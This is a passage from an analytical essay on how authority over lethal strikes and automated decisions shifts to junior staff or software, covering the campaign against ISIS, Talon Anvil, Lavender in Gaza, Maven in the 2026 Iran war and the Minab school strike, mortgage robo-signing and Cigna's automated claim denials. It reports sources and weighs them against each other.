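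Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) gives examples based on interviews with six unnamed defence officials. A machine-gun position in the desert had a value of zero, because no civilian was likely to die. Parts of the Iraqi city of Ramadi had values of 10 or more. In certain areas the rules allowed up to 10 civilian casualties, though an area might be a single city block and the permission might last only a few hours. The riskiest strikes went to the White House for approval. During the US troop surge in Iraq that began in 2007, the value for some targets had been as high as 26, while in Afghanistan in 2010 it was nine. Whoever set these limits therefore strongly influenced which strikes went ahead.

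The system depends on accurate estimates of civilian casualties. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, which reprints a 2021 New York Times series on the air war, describes a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015. The Dutch air force, which was to drop the bombs, accepted only strikes with no expected civilian casualties. US planners changed the choice of weapons until their model predicted none. But displaced families had moved into abandoned houses nearby, and the explosives in the factory also blew up. A military investigation found that as many as 70 civilians had died. The system is meant to encourage planners to rework strikes to reduce harm, but a mistaken estimate of zero also removes the reason to send a strike to a more senior officer.

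Sending more decisions to higher commanders doesn't always save lives. Just Security's *Changes to Rules of Engagement Approval Levels and Civilian Casualties* describes a hypothetical case in which troops under fire from a warehouse need a distant commander's permission to shell it. Because an infantry assault needs no permission, the local commander might order one instead, which might kill more soldiers and civilians.

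### From Florida to the outskirts of Mosul

Some decisions began moving from Central Command in Florida to the task force months before the transfer became public in April 2016. The table's dates come from *Gradualism to a Fault* (2021), an article by the defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth in Air & Space Forces Magazine, except for the last step, which comes from other accounts.

| Date | Who could approve strikes that put civilians at significant risk |
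|---|---|
| August 2014 to September 2015 | A four-star general at Central Command |
| From September 2015 | The three-star commander of the task force, who passed authority on to one-star generals in Baghdad and Erbil |
| About a year later | Colonels in the Baghdad and Erbil strike cells |
| From 26 December 2016 | Some commanders of teams advising local forces |

Each of these officers could approve only strikes below certain limits. Colonel Steve Warren, the coalition's spokesman, told Military Times that the aim was to speed up approvals, since requests no longer had to go "all the way to Tampa". He also said headquarters delegated by type of target. For example, once senior officers had seen enough strikes on oil trucks, they might tell subordinates to stop asking about such strikes.

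This resembles the knowledge hierarchies described earlier, in which junior staff settle familiar cases. The coalition had originally left the trucks alone because it counted the drivers as civilians. Someone senior had to set the rule that the trucks were a legitimate target, and that rule shaped hundreds of later decisions.

Warren said that delegation would not lead to more civilian casualties. But the coalition was also loosening its limits on civilian casualties. The officials who spoke to Military Times said the earlier rules had allowed for such casualties only in very limited cases. This makes it difficult to separate the effect of delegation from the effect of looser limits.

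The December 2016 directive came after the Iraqi attack on Mosul had slowed. CFJC Today's *US changes rules of engagement for Mosul fight in Iraq* (2017), an Associated Press report, shows how it worked. Lieutenant Colonel James Browning was advising an Iraqi division from a village south of the city. When an Iraqi general called to say his troops were under mortar fire, Browning phoned colleagues at another forward base and asked them to find the mortar from the air and destroy it. A few months earlier, the request would have gone through Baghdad. A coalition spokesman confirmed that some troops could now call in air strikes without going through a strike cell.

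*The Air War Against the Islamic State* (Tarini, Haberman and Zeman, 2021), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes the same directive. If an advisory team had its own people to guide aircraft onto a target, its commander could now approve strikes that had once needed a general's approval. The strike cells still approved the vast majority of strikes, because they could usually do it faster than commanders on the ground. Giving lower-level commanders the authority to decide evidently does not always mean that they make most of the decisions.

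### Talon Anvil

Talon Anvil was a secret strike cell in Syria run by Delta Force, an elite US Army unit. In December 2021, the Times reported that the cell had worked around the clock in three shifts, at times with fewer than 20 people. Four current and former military officials said that relatively low-ranking commandos, not top leaders, had ordered most of the strikes. A senior official said that the authority to approve strikes had in effect passed to the senior enlisted soldier on shift, usually a sergeant first class or a master sergeant.

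The cell reportedly sped up its work by claiming self-defence. Offensive strikes required careful checks, often including hours of drone surveillance. Strikes to protect US or allied troops from an imminent threat had far fewer restrictions. Two former members of the task force said that from early 2017 the cell claimed self-defence for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. An Air Force officer who reviewed the strikes said that by late 2018 the wider task force was claiming self-defence for about 80% of the strikes it called in.

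In March 2017, the Talon Anvil cell sent a drone over the Syrian town of Karama to prepare for an offensive due a week later. A former Air Force intelligence officer said the cell told analysts that all civilians had fled. Ground forces had passed on a tip that one building was an enemy training centre, and sensors had picked up a possible enemy phone or radio somewhere in the neighbourhood. The cell bombed the building without waiting for confirmation. The analysts then counted 23 people dead or severely wounded and 30 lightly wounded, and thought they were very likely civilians. A Special Operations official told the Times that strikes on the town on 8 March had killed 16 fighters and no civilians.

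If the intelligence officer's account is right, real urgency can't explain this strike, because the building couldn't move and the offensive was a week away. But the cell was under great pressure to keep the campaign moving, and people under that kind of pressure may treat targets as urgent when they aren't.

Several current and former senior officers denied a widespread pattern of reckless strikes. One senior official acknowledged that Talon Anvil's operators had broad authority to launch defensive strikes and that this sometimes led to bad ones. He said such cases were rare and that operators who showed poor judgement lost their posts.

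### Wes Bryant's reply

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed strikes himself, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022) that enlisted soldiers had never had final authority to approve strikes. Every strike cell worked under a senior commander, and a designated senior officer either approved each strike or delegated that authority to a subordinate commander.

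Bryant also argued that strikes far from the front could count as self-defence, because an artillery piece can threaten allied troops from miles away and the rules set no maximum distance. Slower procedures could take hours or even weeks, but troops in contact with the enemy needed help at once.

Bryant's account and the one in the Times can both be largely true if different people held formal and real authority. For example, a colonel might authorise a cell to carry out defensive strikes overnight. A sergeant might then find a building, decide that the people inside are a threat and ask a pilot to bomb it. The colonel would have formal authority over the strike, but the sergeant would have chosen the building and judged the evidence. Bryant's argument partly supports this reading, because he says that officers defer to experienced enlisted specialists on tough decisions.

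The operator may also have controlled which approval process applied. An approval threshold based on expected deaths works only if the strike goes through the process that estimates them. An operator could avoid much of that process by calling a strike defensive. Air Force lawyers in Qatar became suspicious enough to compare the task force's justifications with drone footage. One officer said some justifications included details that the footage didn't show, such as a man with a gun.

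The operators seem to have had a real choice. Some members of Talon Anvil refused to take part in certain strikes, and pilots sometimes refused to drop bombs. It's less clear that the operators knew enough to choose well. Bryant points to their years of training and experience, but a former task force member said they had little experience running a strike cell and rotated out roughly every four months.

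Superiors also kept some control, and commanders in Qatar and elsewhere had sometimes refused strikes that didn't meet the requirements. But the four officials said their superiors ignored their complaints, and one thought leaders were reluctant to scrutinise a cell that was driving the offensive. If so, the leaders may have had time to check but decided not to. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, their goals were close to the operators', so they had little to gain by interfering.

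The two accounts still conflict on whether an enlisted soldier ever gave the final approval. Records could settle this if they showed which officer the cell consulted before each strike, what that officer saw and how often officers refused, but most of what Talon Anvil did remains classified.

### Did delegation kill more civilians?

Bryant cites a 2018 Pentagon review that found that delegating approval "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". That finding deserves less weight than he gives it. As Just Security pointed out, the review does not try to explain why casualties rose between 2015 and 2017, according to its first footnote. Two members of the study group also objected to the review's conclusions about mistaken identity. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, they argued that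 interviews with military staff were unlikely to uncover such mistakes, because staff generally don't know when they have made one.

The evidence on the other side isn't conclusive either. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who co-wrote the review, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria had risen every year that Talon Anvil operated and was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. But the United States had fewer troops on the ground in Syria and relied more on reports from local allies. These differences could have raised the rate even if generals had approved every strike.

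### Audits after the strike

Waldman and Paradis accept that troops sometimes need to skip the normal process, but object that nothing discouraged them from doing so routinely. They propose an automatic, independent audit of every strike that skips any of the process, with stricter audits the more a unit leaves out. They cite a ruling on targeted killings in which Israel's Supreme Court required an independent investigation after each attack. An operator who knows somebody will check the evidence may be slower to call a distant building an imminent threat.

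A prompt audit after a strike would leave the decision with the operator, so it wouldn't cause delays in an emergency. It could also reveal problems that are nobody's fault. On 18 March 2019, a Special Forces officer ordered a strike near the Syrian town of Baghuz after looking at footage from a standard-definition drone and seeing no civilians. A high-definition drone was filming the same place for staff in Qatar, who saw women and children. Central Command told The New York Times that the task force hadn't known about the better drone. It said that the bombs had killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it couldn't tell whether the other 60 were civilians. According to The Washington Times (2022), a review three years later found that the commander had acted within the rules but had relied on incomplete and inaccurate data. After a prompt audit, the next commander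 could have known to ask what other drones were overhead.

The auditors would need to be more independent than the military's usual investigators. In many of the 1,311 casualty assessments that the Times obtained, the command that had approved the strike also examined it. Investigators visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. One idea in the 2018 review was for the next level of command to oversee casualty review boards, according to Army Times' *Pentagon review calls for changes to how US investigates reports* (2019). That would be better than units assessing themselves, but the next level might be the one that had delegated the decision.

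Auditors would also need video of the strikes. Waldman and Paradis report that the team tracking civilian harm received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. Two people who had worked with Talon Anvil said it turned cameras away shortly before impact. An audit rule would have to treat missing video as a problem in itself, or operators could avoid scrutiny by recording less.

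Audits take time too, and the coalition already had a backlog of casualty reports that went unexamined for months. If 80% of strikes needed an audit, the auditors could approve strikes as superficially as an overloaded commander would. It might be better to audit a random sample thoroughly, provided operators couldn't predict which strikes would be in it.

### Before and after Project Maven

The approval changes from 2015 to 2017 cannot have been a response to large numbers of AI-generated targets in Iraq and Syria. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to recognise people and vehicles in images and video, reached the two countries only in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. By then, colonels and advisers could already approve strikes, and Talon Anvil had reportedly been claiming self-defence for most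 of the year. If an army lets more junior officers approve strikes after it adopts AI, the AI may therefore not be the cause.

An abundance of targets could still have led to delegation in this period, because people can generate many targets without AI. US surveillance flights rose from 5,574 in the first ten months of the campaign to 8,104 in the next ten, according to Tarini and colleagues. The number of bombs and missiles used each month grew from fewer than 200 in August 2014 to more than 3,000 by mid-2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that there were enough approvers to cover the whole day only after colonels gained authority. Senior officers' limited time may therefore have been part of the reason for delegating. But delegation also contributed to the increase in bombing, because faster approvals made more strikes possible.

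The comparison is less reliable after December 2017. The estimate that 80% of strikes invoked self-defence dates from late 2018, when Maven was already in use, and the share of strikes it assisted is classified. Shabibi reports one known case, from the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack. A survivor said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

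In that case the machine supplied a single candidate during a raid, and the commander on the ground made the decision. A commander of the same rank could have made the same decision if a human analyst had spotted the vehicle. To show that AI moved authority to lower ranks, researchers would need to find that units with Maven delegated more than similar units without it, under the same rules and at a similar pace of fighting.

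## Machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

Software proposed far more targets in Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026 than anyone has documented for Maven's early use in Iraq and Syria, so these wars are a better test of whether an abundance of targets gives junior staff control. But in Gaza, lower-ranking officers received more authority within hours of the war's start, and in Iran, the best-documented mistake seems to have involved a decision by senior commanders.

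### An order on the first day

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen attacked Israel, killing 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages, according to Israeli figures. Common Dreams notes that within hours, Israeli military leaders issued an order that changed who could approve strikes on Gaza. The New York Times revealed the order in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets.

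Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, which summarises the Times investigation, says the order let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets even if the strike could kill up to 20 civilians. According to The Jerusalem Post, officers of that rank had never before been allowed to attack at such high risk to civilians. Formal authority had moved down the ranks, although these officers weren't junior.

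The order also loosened the limits themselves. Officers could now strike rank-and-file militants at home, among relatives and neighbours, whereas the military had previously attacked them only when they were alone outside. As with the US changes in Iraq and Syria, this makes it hard to tell how much delegation mattered by itself. If generals had kept the right to approve every strike under the same limit of 20, they might have approved many of the same strikes, but more slowly.

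Reuters reports that on a few occasions the high command itself approved strikes that it knew would put as many as 100 civilians at risk. This fits Aghion and Tirole's expectation that superiors keep the decisions that matter most to them, but a limit on each strike does not limit the total harm. An officer can approve ten strikes that each risk 20 civilians, 200 in total, without asking anyone more senior, while a single strike that risks 25 exceeds the officer's limit. A daily cap on the total number of civilians put at risk would have dealt with this problem, but the military removed the one it had.

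Whether a strike fell within the limit of 20 also depended on an estimate. The Times found that the military often used a crude statistical model, based mainly on mobile phone use, instead of watching the building at length. Suppose 40 people normally live in a building and phone use in the district has fallen by 75%. The model might estimate that ten people are still there, which is within the officer's limit. But if all the residents have stayed and 20 displaced relatives have joined them, 60 people are inside. The officer would then be deciding a case that should have gone to someone more senior, without either of them knowing.

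From November 2023, the military tightened the rules, for instance by halving the number of civilians officers could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets. The rules were still far more permissive than before the war. Leaders can take back openly delegated authority fairly easily by issuing another order. Authority that has passed to subordinates through perfunctory approval is harder to take back, because there may be no order to revoke and the leaders may not know they have lost it.

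### Twenty seconds for each name

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, described an AI system of the same name that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. The investigation relied on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. According to +972's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Lavender ranked everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to be a militant and marked those above a certain threshold. A second system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list to their homes, and a third, Habsora, proposed buildings as targets.

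Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, according to a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). The officers did not have to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One source said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

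According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, officers knew that Lavender misidentified people in roughly 10% of cases. At that rate, a list of 10,000 names would include about 1,000 mistakes, and checking the person's sex would catch few of them. For example, if 900 of the 1,000 were men, the check would remove only the other 100.

If this account is right, the officers approved targets with little scrutiny, but that doesn't mean they gained much authority. The Dutch intelligence officers had time to discuss which burglary hotspots to drop from a briefing, whereas an officer who has 20 seconds and doesn't look at the evidence can't make a similar choice about a person. The software and whoever set its threshold would have largely determined who was on the list. Officers may have had more control over when and how to strike, but it's unclear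 whether those who spent 20 seconds on a name also assessed the danger to the neighbours.

The number of names doesn't fully explain the 20-second checks either. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 10,000 names needs about 56 hours. At 30 minutes each, the same list takes 5,000 hours, which 50 officers working ten hours a day could finish in ten days. The 30 minutes is illustrative, and establishing whether someone is a militant could take far longer. Still, the army could have called up reservists to help, or raised Lavender's threshold and checked a shorter list properly.

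### Which came first

In Gaza, as in Iraq and Syria, formal delegation seems to have come before the surge in machine-generated targets. The order came within hours of the attack, so it can hardly have been a response to Lavender suspects that had built up during the war.

This doesn't completely rule out that AI influenced the order. In 2021, a book called *The Human-Machine Team* appeared under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", and Abraham identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Senior people in Israeli intelligence had therefore been thinking about combining people and AI well before the war, and some commanders may have expected more targets than they could review. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that this expectation was the reason for the order.

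The looser rules may also have created much of the demand for machine-generated targets, rather than only resulting from them. A list of tens of thousands of low-level suspects has little military use if officers can attack them only when they are alone outside, but much more once officers can bomb them at home and accept up to 20 civilian deaths. +972 Magazine reports that military officials also lowered the criteria for who could be killed at home. The rules may therefore have created much of the supply too, since lowering a threshold adds names to the list without any improvement in the software.

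This is evidence for the rival claim that authority goes to the people who set the rules. Those who chose what score counted as suspicious and how many civilian deaths were acceptable shaped thousands of cases. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly told +972 Magazine that how the army used these systems was a matter of "human decisions".

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military disputes that its officers deferred to a machine. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says the computer-generated data is only advisory and humans still make the key targeting decisions. That could be accurate about who has formal authority even if officers rarely disagreed with the software.

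In its reply to the Times, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) said its directives had always required commanders to apply the basic rules of the law of armed conflict in every strike, including distinguishing fighters from civilians and taking precautions. It acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. In the reply, the IDF did not dispute that mid-ranking officers received more authority, and it did not say how long they spent on each target.

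Some evidence also suggests a more careful process. The Lieber Institute's *Inside IDF Targeting*, based on a visit to the Israeli military, explains that planners propose targets and military lawyers review each one. More legal experts, including reservists, join them when fighting breaks out. The report describes the lawyers as exceptionally competent. Targets prepared in advance could receive this review while officers approve names from Lavender much more quickly. Lawyers may also assume that the intelligence is right, and so conclude that it's lawful to attack a militant without finding out whether the man in the house is one.

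Urgency is a more serious alternative explanation. The IDF says about 3,000 gunmen invaded on 7 October and militants fired almost 3,000 rockets in a few hours, against limited forces that were taken by surprise. Requiring a general to approve each strike that afternoon could easily have caused fatal delays, even if the software had produced few targets. Urgency is a weaker explanation for strikes on people the army tracked to their homes weeks later, especially junior members of Hamas. And if urgency was the main reason for the order, the military could have let it expire once the invasion was over instead of only tightening it in November.

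Records of how often officers rejected Lavender's suspects would help settle the disagreement. If 10% of the names were wrong and officers caught most of the mistakes, they should have rejected nearly one name in ten. A rejection rate close to zero would support the sources who described the officers' approval as a rubber stamp. The military doesn't seem to have published a rejection rate.

### A thousand targets in a day

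The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds or less, with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The total reached 13,000 after a month, an average of a little over 400 a day after the first day.

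By then, Maven did more than recognise vehicles in drone footage. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that it combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that staff could plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which reduced hours or days of work to minutes.

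The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Maven included Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This is close to the number of targets struck, but planners could have rejected many suggestions and added targets of their own.

None of this shows who approved the strikes. A planner who can prepare a strike in minutes may gain influence over which strikes reach a commander, especially if the commander has no time to consider alternatives. But the commander could use the combined picture to follow cases that used to stay with lower-level staff. Like the business software that Bloom and colleagues studied, Maven could move some decisions down to junior staff and others up to commanders.

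Approvers may also have had more than 86 seconds for each target on the first day. Many can work at once, and a letter that 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to the Pentagon says the administration had spent weeks planning the war. A team that spent three weeks preparing 1,000 targets would have handled about 48 a day. Commanders therefore probably had more time to check fixed targets, such as buildings, for the first day than for any later day, although this was less true of targets that moved, such as people and vehicles.

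Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. If he is right, the people with formal authority to decide may have had little real control during the campaign. But Feldstein wasn't describing measured review times, and O'Connor gives none.

By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. Software can find targets and plan strikes faster, but the number of targets depends on what a military considers worth attacking. Cooper's superiors could stop, wait for new targets or accept less important ones. That choice belongs to senior leaders and affects far more people than any operator's decision about a single building.

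### The school in Minab

One of the strikes on 28 February hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died. The senators' letter cites reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children killed at 123, and O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children.

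As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon hadn't released the findings of its investigation. The account below comes mostly from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that, according to people familiar with the case, the US military had probably made an intelligence error about the target. More detail came in July from Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, and in September from US press reports summarised by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The table combines these with the senators' letter.

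| Date | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Years before the strike | The US military classified the site as an Iranian naval facility |
| 2018 | Commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | An analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but the tool the analyst used wasn't connected to the main targeting database |
| Later years | Others reviewed the site several times, and nobody updated the database |
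| Before the strike | Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date |
| 28 February 2026 | A US strike hit the school |
| Within a week | An initial assessment indicated that the United States was responsible |
| April 2026 | An outside general submitted a report to Central Command, which held on to it |

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence. Two of Cohen's sources said that commanders ignored the prompts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike.

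If that's right, senior people decided to skip the check despite the warnings, so the decision didn't move down to junior staff. It also isn't a clear case of overload. Commanders could have waited for a new satellite image of a building that had stood in the same place for years. They were short of time because the war was about to start, and their superiors had chosen when to start it.

CNN's account leaves unclear whether the commanders ignored the warnings separately for each target or waived them for the whole list. If they waived them all at once, they were setting a rule, and anyone lower down could reasonably have assumed that old intelligence was now acceptable. If they saw a warning for each target and approved the strike anyway, their approval was perfunctory. Somebody else would then have had real authority over the choice of the Minab site, but it's difficult to say who. The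 people on duty in February 2026 may have relied on the old classification in the database, without any of them making a judgement about the building.

The 2019 analyst's experience is almost the opposite of junior staff gaining control. The analyst recorded the right information, but it did not influence the decision. This was a kind of uncertainty absorption, in which the superiors relied on an old summary while newer evidence that contradicted it was in another system.

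### Who was meant to notice

The reports disagree about how much AI contributed. Semafor's sources blamed people. Someone working from old intelligence could have made the same mistake without AI, since they probably wouldn't have questioned the site's military status unless they compared old and new satellite images. It's unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

Investigators also blamed excessive reliance on AI, according to press reports summarised by CCTV. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. If both accounts are right, some staff thought Maven was doing a check that Palantir didn't consider part of the software's role.

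In the 600-candidate example, an approver loses authority because they have too little time to check, and they know it. At Central Command, some people may have lost it because they thought the check had already been done, even though they had time to do it themselves. A longer deadline wouldn't necessarily have helped them. They needed to know which checks the software had done for each target, for instance "image compared with a 2026 photograph" or "no comparison made".

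This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report, because staff who saw warnings about old intelligence shouldn't have needed an alert from Maven. Perhaps the warnings appeared in databases that senior commanders or their staff used, while others saw only Maven. Or the two sets of sources may have been trying to shift the blame, one to the commanders and the other to the software. The unpublished investigation could show who saw which warnings. Until it is published, it's risky to treat Minab as a typical case of people trusting AI too much.

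One strike also cannot represent all 13,000. The first day's targets included Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose killing very likely received more attention than the Minab site apparently did. Senior leaders probably examined a few targets in great detail and hardly looked at many others. Both an average review time and a rule requiring the same general to sign for every target would hide this difference.

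### Making the judgement before the war

If commanders can't properly review hundreds of targets a day, they could make more of the judgements before an operation begins. They might decide which kinds of building are legitimate targets, how many civilian deaths are acceptable, how recent the intelligence must be and when a case has to go to someone more senior. During the fighting, officers would then only have to check whether a target met these conditions.

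Preparation makes it easier for lawyers and analysts to object, because they can challenge a rule in a planning meeting more easily than a strike that is due in five minutes. It can also be practical. If a fresh check of one building takes two hours, checking 1,000 buildings would take 2,000 hours, or four days for 50 analysts working ten hours a day. The United States reportedly had weeks. If Central Command was as short of civilian-harm staff as the earlier press reports suggest, it may not have had 50 people to spare, but it could have started with the sites that had warnings.

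Yet the classification of the Minab site was a judgement made in advance, and it became wrong when the site became a school. Early judgements are safer for things that rarely change, such as whether a commander may bomb a hospital, than for facts about who is inside a building. For those facts, it would be better to decide in advance how quickly the information goes out of date. A target's approval could lapse if nobody had looked at a new image within, say, 30 days. Officers would then have to act to keep an old target on the list, rather than to remove it.

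There is a different objection in the case of Gaza: Israel had stricter rules before the war, and its leaders replaced them within hours. Rules made in peacetime can't bind the people who are entitled to change them. It might help if a second authority outside the chain of command had to approve looser limits, or if emergency changes expired after a few days unless leaders renewed them. Such requirements could get people killed if they delayed a response to an invasion. Automatic expiry seems less dangerous, since commanders could act immediately and would have to reconsider the looser limits only a few days later.

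The Minab warnings had a similar weakness, because senior commanders could apparently bypass them. A system could instead block a target from going to approval until somebody checked it or signed a waiver for that building. Ignoring 1,000 warnings would then at least take more work than ignoring one, and there would be a record of who had taken the risk. But if a commander's staff could sign all the waivers with one click, the signatures would be perfunctory.

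If an advance rule wrongly classifies a type of building as military, officers who follow the rule carefully will hit many such buildings. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who studied civilian casualties in Syria, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides. That probably goes too far, because a check after a strike can't help the people the strike killed, though it can protect people in other buildings that planners chose in the same way.

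After the Minab strike, this kind of learning seems to have been slow. Cohen reports that the military normally follows a notable strike with a full review of the satellite images and other intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Nobody had ordered one by early July. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. But Central Command let only a handful of officers see that investigation's interviews, even though commanders who were still launching strikes might have used them to avoid similar mistakes. By the time the report reached Central Command in April, the campaign had hit at least 13,000 targets.

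## Inquiries into automated documents, alerts, claims and police leads

Courts, regulators and official inquiries can demand emails, personnel files and sworn testimony, so they can sometimes establish who made a decision in much more detail than anyone has for the wars in Gaza and Iran. The six civilian cases here involve home foreclosures, money laundering, health insurance, welfare debts, child protection and arrests. In most of them, somebody junior or in a hurry put their name to the result but often had little control over it.

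### Vice presidents who could only sign

In 23 US states and jurisdictions, the company that manages a mortgage generally must go to court before taking the borrower's home. An employee swears in an affidavit that the borrower has fallen behind and owes a certain sum. Judges usually decide these cases on the documents, without a trial, so the affidavit is an important check.

Foreclosures rose sharply after 2007. By the end of 2010, 2.4 million mortgages were in foreclosure, according to the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), a joint report by US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS). The housing crash produced these cases, not better software, but the people who had to check them were in the same position as staff who must check large numbers of machine-generated options.

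Some Wells Fargo employees admitted to federal inspectors that they signed as many as 600 documents a day, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). (HUD, the US housing department, insured the loans.) Most signers checked only that their own name was typed correctly, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

The bank had given some of the signers the title "vice president of loan documentation". One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another on a factory production line. They told the inspectors that they had the title only so that they could sign affidavits. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) describes similar titles at JPMorgan Chase, where they also carried no other duties or authority.

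This is the closest precedent for formal authority moving down a hierarchy because there was too much to approve. A former factory worker had the right to swear to a court on the bank's behalf, but the signers had very little real authority. In March 2008, Wells Fargo's management cut the time for processing affidavits from between five and seven days to one or two. Signers learned by email that documents would arrive by 9 a.m., that they had to sign them by noon, and that they should set aside 30 minutes a day for this. They often signed more than 100 in a morning, which left less than 18 seconds for each if they kept to the recommended half hour.

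One mid-level manager and her staff began reading and verifying every affidavit, in what she intended as a two-week study of how many people the department needed to check them properly. Within days the backlog was so large that upper management noticed and told her to go back to signing without reading. This is unusually good evidence about perfunctory approval, because the same people, handling the same documents, couldn't keep up once they started checking. It also suggests that their superiors knew about the problem. The account comes from the manager herself, though Wells Fargo's managers and lawyers attended many of the inspectors' interviews, which probably discouraged exaggeration.

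The decision about which homes to take came mostly from the loan records and from whoever had already put the loan in the queue. The signers could have refused to sign, but without reading the file they could not tell which affidavits to refuse.

Proper checks would probably have left most foreclosures unchanged. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS examined about 2,800 files from 14 companies and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that the companies had the documents they needed to foreclose. But a limited number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was making the agreed payments under a trial plan to keep the home. The amounts in affidavits could also be wrong. The HUD Office of Inspector General reported that when inspectors asked JPMorgan Chase to support the amounts in 36 affidavits,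 the bank could do so for only four, three of which contained errors.

Responsibility mostly fell on the companies. Five of them reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required signers to have personal knowledge of what they swore to, and banned volume-based pay that encouraged undue haste. The inspectors recommended action against lawyers who might have broken professional rules, but not against the signers.

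One executive, Lorraine Brown, did go to prison. She ran DocX, a firm that prepared mortgage documents for these companies. Under her direction, employees forged the signatures of authorised staff, and DocX hired temporary workers as cheap signers, some of whom signed thousands of documents a day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years* puts the total at more than a million fraudulent documents. Her crime was fraud, so we can't infer from her sentence how a court would treat a manager who gave honest clerks too much to sign.

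### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

At the health insurer Cigna, doctors employed as medical directors kept the formal authority to reject claims on medical grounds. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on those grounds.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. Internal records reportedly showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once.

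At Cigna, the lack of individual review led to the large number of denials, rather than resulting from overload. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014, officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, which they estimated would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had needed a $300 review, Cigna would have lost money on them.

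In the overload model, approvers stop checking because there are too many candidates. But at Cigna, if this account is right, there were so many denials because the company had made them almost effortless to approve. Hiring enough doctors to review each claim properly would have slowed the system and also removed the reason for denying many of the claims.

The people who wrote the list therefore had most of the real authority. Adding the nerve test to it decided about 17,800 cases a year in advance. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx cases.

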